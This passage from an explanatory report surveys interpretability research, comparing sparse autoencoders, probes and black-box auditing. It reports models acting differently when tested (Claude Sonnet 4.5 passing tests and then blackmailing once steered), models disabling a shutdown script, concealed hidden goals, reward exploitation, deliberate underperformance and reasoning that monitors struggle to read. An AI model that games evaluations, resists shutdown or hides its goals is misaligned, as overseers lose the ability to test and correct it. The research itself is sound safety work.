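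Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These lost at most 0.0024 on familiar messages but 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered for the task. This loss doesn't fully explain the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the concepts it needed. It may also have represented the accidental patterns as neatly as the real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't favor the real ones. The team ended up unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the baseline. The task was also a hard test for any new method, since the baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement.

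SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. Looking at which features best separated the two sets of messages, they noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have used them to tell the sets apart without learning anything about harm. The researchers cleaned the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe they were comparing SAEs against.

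The team would not have changed its plans over one disappointing task, but other groups were also reporting poor results for SAEs in steering and in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simple baselines could match the apparent advantages of SAEs, including their use for spotting flaws in a dataset. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. There were exceptions; for example, Anthropic's researchers found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse.

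The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and moved its own effort elsewhere. It still recommends SAEs to researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for. Two of Nanda's students, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were using SAEs to study hallucination when they happened to find features whose response to a name depends on whether the model knows facts about it. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unknown people, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Google DeepMind also kept publishing SAEs for others to use, including a large set called Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

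### From a distant goal to a task for today

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues drew a general method from this experience. Their overall aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well for humanity. They start a project with an account of how it might help, and use that account to choose a more specific goal that would bring them closer to the aim, which they call a North Star. Because the North Star usually concerns future models, they work on a proxy task instead. They consider a proxy good if success on it would convince them that they had moved towards the North Star.

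Then they try to solve the task with the quickest methods: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing or steering. They develop something more complicated only if these fail. The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, tend to prefer fancy techniques. Casper had made much the same complaint, and the team credits him in the post as an influence.

The team also wants researchers to choose problems where their experience gives them an advantage. This work includes carefully investigating strange behaviour, even without looking inside the model, and using a model's internals to control it without explaining it. The team says that much of this isn't mechanistic interpretability.

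A proxy can stop tracking the goal it stands for. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark because it notices when a model writes "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends trying to break one's own results, testing them on different data, and replacing a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. An outside review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the team's change of direction but considers proxy failure the main danger in the approach, because a proxy becomes more likely to diverge from its goal the harder researchers optimise for it. The remedies depend on judgement because researchers can't directly measure how well a proxy predicts success on future models.

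Even a task designed to test understanding can have this problem. In one experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who hadn't been told the goal tried to find it. Nanda's team regards the task as a good proxy for finding hidden goals in dangerous systems. But the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. It isn't clear that these methods would work on a real case.

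### When a model knows it is being tested

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's small interpretability team at Anthropic took two prompts, one telling the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other, which gave them a direction for "I am being tested". When they removed this direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations during the evaluations, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time.

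In the terms of Nanda's team, the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and suppressing the effect in Sonnet 4.5 is the proxy task. Ordinary methods, such as writing more realistic tests, were weak here because a model that recognises AI-written text will identify most tests made with little effort. SAEs did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts, although Nanda's team says it would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier.

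The authors acknowledge a possible flaw in the 8% figure. The direction might carry concepts related to misalignment as well as the idea of being tested, so the steering could have caused bad behaviour that Sonnet 4.5 would never have shown in real use. They don't think this happened, but several other directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested and did not lead to blackmail. Those directions may have left an unspoken suspicion in place, or the ones that did lead to blackmail may have contained something extra. The rate of bad behaviour can't show which explanation is right, so the case is stronger evidence that steering changes what a test measures than that the model's true rate is 8%.

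### Why Gemini disabled a shutdown script

One investigation by Nanda's team needed no access to the model's internals. Other researchers had given models a series of maths problems to solve at a computer's command line. Partway through, a model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down before it had finished. It could find and disable the shutdown script, and some models did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

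Nanda told Wiblin that he had worried the behaviour might be real resistance, while his manager thought it was boring. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan began by reading what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it reasoned. Gemini wrote that it had been told to finish the problems and couldn't do so if it was switched off. Sometimes it wrote that the shutdown script might be a puzzle the user wanted it to solve. This suggested that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions. Rajamanoharan tested this by adding to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the resistance fell to zero. Gemini also complied when the prompt said that it would be deleted and replaced by a better model, which is evidence against a drive to preserve itself, at least in this setting.

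The explanation may not extend to other models. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

Written reasoning can also be misleading. Nanda described asking models whether magnesium or aluminium has the larger atomic number, then asking again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers, with a plausible argument for each. In the Gemini case, the reasoning only suggested a hypothesis, which the team tested by changing the prompt. But models may increasingly leave out the reasoning that would suggest the right hypothesis. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems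 without writing out its reasoning. He also cited OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the written reasoning, the team's easiest method, could therefore become less useful, and methods that read activations more necessary.

### Two weeks to follow a hunch

Nanda's team still allows for projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task. It asks researchers to start in a realistic setting where they are likely to find something important, such as a deployed model that deceives people, or the records of a leading model's training. Toy models and very small language models don't qualify, because findings from them may be quirks of the model, so projects on them need a more convincing argument.

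The researchers then set a time limit, which the team itself aims to keep to two weeks. Until then, they can explore whatever interests them, though they should stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should drop that line of work or try another approach to the same problem. The team would allow one extension, also with a time limit.

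The confirming task can be modest. Predicting what a particular intervention will do may be enough, as long as researchers can describe the result without using interpretability concepts. If an SAE feature has an effect and seems, from the text that activates it, to represent being tested, that is weak evidence. Researchers have better evidence if a direction made from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

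Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, took roughly this approach. They compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from, and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When given that word, the base model was fairly good at going back and correcting itself. They guessed that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

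Olah's colleagues would probably have passed the two-week check with their curve detectors, since they could soon predict how the neurons would respond to a rotated image. They might have had more trouble justifying their choice of an image classifier. Researchers can learn little directly about deception in a language model from studying one, so under the rules of Nanda's team they would have needed a good argument for spending months on it.

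### Lindsey's looser way of working

Lindsey starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries things until he understands it. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them. In one project, a student, Christina Lu, and her collaborators wanted to learn what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They experimented for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. This gave them their first hypotheses to test, such as whether holding the model close to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. If they had insisted on a proxy task at the start, they might have made no progress.

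The Sonnet 4.5 work also began this way. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. If they had chosen the direction because it produced blackmail, they would have learned nothing about how the model normally behaves. Yet Nanda's team presents this project as a worked example of research that starts from a goal and a proxy task. The project supports their preference for simple methods and realistic models much better than it supports choosing the task first.

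The Google DeepMind authors attribute Lindsey's success partly to taste and partly to opportunity. His team is among the first to examine each new Claude model, so it is likely to come across something important however it searches. They think this justifies fewer restrictions, but doubt that most of their readers are in the same position.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. One of its newer methods combines the two approaches. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to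 describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They trained for reconstruction, as with an SAE, but also tested the method on a practical task, where AI agents using it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model outperformed the baselines.

### One bet among several

In *A Pragmatic Vision*, Nanda's team argues that an additional interpretability researcher who shares their goals is more likely to do good by working on safety problems in modern models and using proxy tasks to check the results. They don't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop. They regard it as one bet among several and say they can't rule out its success, but they think interpretability can be useful without it. They also argue, and expect this to be more controversial, that people should judge reverse-engineering like any other approach, by what it achieves on tasks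 rather than by how small its approximation error is.

They are pessimistic about full understanding for several reasons. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones missed. Networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, so the experiment may not reveal what the part did. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, which adds steps that an analysis of a single pass through the network doesn't cover. They suspect that networks have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the messy rules.

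The recommendation also depends on how soon the research needs to be useful. The authors want it to be useful within about ten years, and give particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. They concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they expect researchers to do too much of it, because many find it the most appealing kind of work.

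They are less sure that too many people work on reverse-engineering specifically. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, while Nanda counted a couple of hundred people in the whole field that summer. The comparison is rough because the review uses a loose category that includes the philosopher David Chalmers.

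The team has continued with its pragmatic approach. It calls itself the Language Model Interpretability team, without the word "mechanistic", in a later series of informal updates collected on team member Engels's page. One update describes very simple AI agents that reliably find interesting behavioural differences between two models. Another traces many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and discusses filtering those examples.

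Cammarata, who studied the curve detectors with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has made a new case for reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported in October that Nanda also disputes this argument.

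## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

Nanda's team doubts that anyone can fully understand a large network, but hopes to be useful anyway. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for trying in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), posted the same month as the team's own post. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify the attempt. This was his personal opinion, which other members of OpenAI's interpretability team may not share.

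### Can anyone understand a whole network?

Gao compares interpretability with debugging software. A programmer can look for a fault by making the program print a few values, but each run reveals little, and the values can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way when its behaviour fits more than one explanation, for instance when it may be scheming against its developers. He also wants knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which he expects to be very different from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

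Nanda's team had complained that nobody knew how small an SAE's error had to be. Gao favours tests with a clearer end point. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations of its features, and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also test their account of a circuit with causal scrubbing, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did on Casper's puzzle. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves plenty of progress to measure. But researchers can't yet use a test on which everything scores zero to see which approach is ahead, and these tests don't measure usefulness.

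His main evidence of progress is an experiment by his own team. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

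The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well. When they disabled only the circuit, performance fell sharply, so the model depended on it.

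The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects which kind it is. An attention head then copies the kind to the end of the string. A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Olah asks for falsifiable predictions like this one. Each circuit took only about a day to interpret.

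The experiment shows that people can build a small language model with readable circuits, but not that they can read the models already in use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. The team also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it chose the circuits it studied by hand because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many single weights can be explained on their own in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

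Gao and colleagues made an early attempt to explain an existing model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with a translator between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the existing model's activations, the existing model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest doing this for a narrow subject such as deception, which would require fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

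In the leading comment under Gao's post, a reader argues that full understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold. Gao might settle for a person being able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But being certain of an answer would still require all the detail, because hidden structure anywhere in the network could make it wrong. If Gao accepts answers that are well supported but not certain, the commenter sees little difference between his programme and pragmatic interpretability. Even those answers are hard to get, because networks compensate for disabled parts and contain components that push against the right output. The commenter still wants ambitious work to continue, partly because it may carry over better to very different systems.

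This objection most weakens Olah's hope of checking a complete list of features for deception, which needs that certainty. It weakens Gao's comparison less, since programmers use debuggers on software that none of them fully understands. Another commenter thought critics expected results too soon, and considered an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour.

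Cammarata thinks researchers have overestimated how tangled networks are. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, which helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools. He reports that with later design improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to language models and found that their neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. If this holds up, researchers may not need SAEs to untangle networks first. They would still have to work out how many readable neurons together produce one decision, so the leading commenter's objection would remain.

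### Newton, Darwin and the two-week limit

One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that asking researchers how their work will be useful steers them away from important discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Considering only plans that would work within ten years could, on this view, have steered them away from that work.

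Other readers disagreed. One replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had helped create the dangers of AI. The original reader answered that deep learning rose when the field stopped trying to understand cognition and pursued measurable results, but admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to past events.

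Nanda's team accepts that curiosity can lead to breakthroughs but thinks the field already relies on it too much. In the team's view, sticking with a great idea is easier than identifying one, and the two-week limit helps researchers drop ideas that aren't great. The team would allow more time for work that is slow to produce results, such as designing new kinds of network.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about how many people should work this way, because nobody remembers the curious researchers who found nothing. Interpretability has examples of its own. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. Researchers discovered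 induction heads by reverse-engineering very small transformers. Nanda's team would now accept such models as a starting point only with a convincing argument. But this success made models more capable, not necessarily safer.

The claim that there is too much curiosity-driven work rests largely on the team's impression of the field, and the team admits that the balance is hard to judge. The claim may also have become less true since December 2025, because Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards practical work as well. Advice about what another researcher should work on depends on what the others are doing.

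### Looking inside a model or questioning it

Both Casper and Nanda's team want methods that use a model's internals to show an advantage over simpler ones. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which Nanda's team considers a good proxy task, four teams tried to find a model's hidden goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded the model, and researchers had also trained the model to conceal it. Three of the teams found the goal. People can therefore uncover an objective that a model conceals, but the result is weak evidence about which tools they needed, because four teams are a small sample, some successes depended on a search of the training documents, and nobody can replay the game with people who know the answer.

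In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to disclose it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

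The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which another AI model wrote varied pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with tougher training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found that bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 15 with two of the black-box tools.

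Part of this gap may come from how the researchers set up the tools. The SAE tool analysed activations from 50 general prompts, while the best black-box tools used a second model to write prompts that followed up on the agent's hypotheses. Without that help, the same black-box techniques did no better than chat. The agent also missed good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

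Black-box methods also depend on how much a model's outputs reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits of clinical models with planted biases succeeded more often when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (correlation 0.79). Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

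In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by secret rules that used between one and four of ten listed facts. To vary how much the models revealed about their rules, they trained a third to explain their rule truthfully and a third to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An AI system saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

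Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If a model's explanation gives away the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. A benchmark that ignores this could credit a tool for information that a simple question would have produced.

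The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Help beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
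| A program that knows the form of the rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how much a slight change in each part of the input would affect the decision, and relevance patching is a related method. Both helped when the model gave no explanation or a false one. Asking the model worked best when the model was truthful. SAEs and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of features through the network, gave no reliable gain. In another test, signals from SAEs were no better than chance at separating the facts in a rule from other facts. A model may represent a car's price whether or not the price affects its decision.

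The last row of the table weakens the case for gradients, because a simple program without access to the model's internals did almost as well by taking a vote among rules that fitted the ten decisions. But the program relied on the fact that the rules were decision trees, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they came from an existing public collection and hadn't been trained on models with these rules. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, but it improved on relevance patching by only a point or two.

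*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that all use a model's internals. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the right answer. Researchers pick features that seem to represent this position, then copy their values from the model's run on a question whose answer is third into its run on one whose answer is first. If they picked the right features, the model should now choose the third option. In one such task, on Gemma 2 2B, a method that learns its features from the hypothesis under test passed 79% of these checks, averaged across layers. The plain dimensions of the activations passed 56%, and SAE features passed 48%. On nearly all the other tasks, SAE features also did no better than plain dimensions.

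Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of finding the connections that matter most for a task. The best methods, which estimate each connection's effect from gradients, did far better than random selection, and the team concludes that the field has made real progress. But no method reliably found a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and the models may not have one. The benchmark tests whether a method can locate a concept researchers already have in mind. Nanda's team had also found SAEs weak at this. The benchmark can't show whether SAEs can lead researchers to new concepts, or whether a black-box method would have been enough.

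### The main groups in late 2026

Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey describes a growing need for forensic work, such as investigating the incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, because such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does basic science, though some of it no longer starts from the smallest parts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) begins by observing that people can describe and deliberately use only a small part of their brain activity. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argues that the representations a model can put into words form a similar workspace.

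Google DeepMind's team has kept to its pragmatic approach. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues proposed building a series of readable models, up to GPT-3's level of ability, to learn which patterns to look for in larger ones. OpenAI has also shown interest in Cammarata's more optimistic view. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

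Like Casper, the academics who call for "actionable" interpretability want findings that people can use, but they leave room for theory. The Stanford essay disputes that the field has produced little of practical value and lists model improvements that began with interpretability research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that people will mistake useful tools for understanding. It warns that a tool for describing activations in words may report that a model was thinking about being tested when the activation contains nothing of the kind. The same risk applies to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, so an investigator relying on a single description needs another way to check it.
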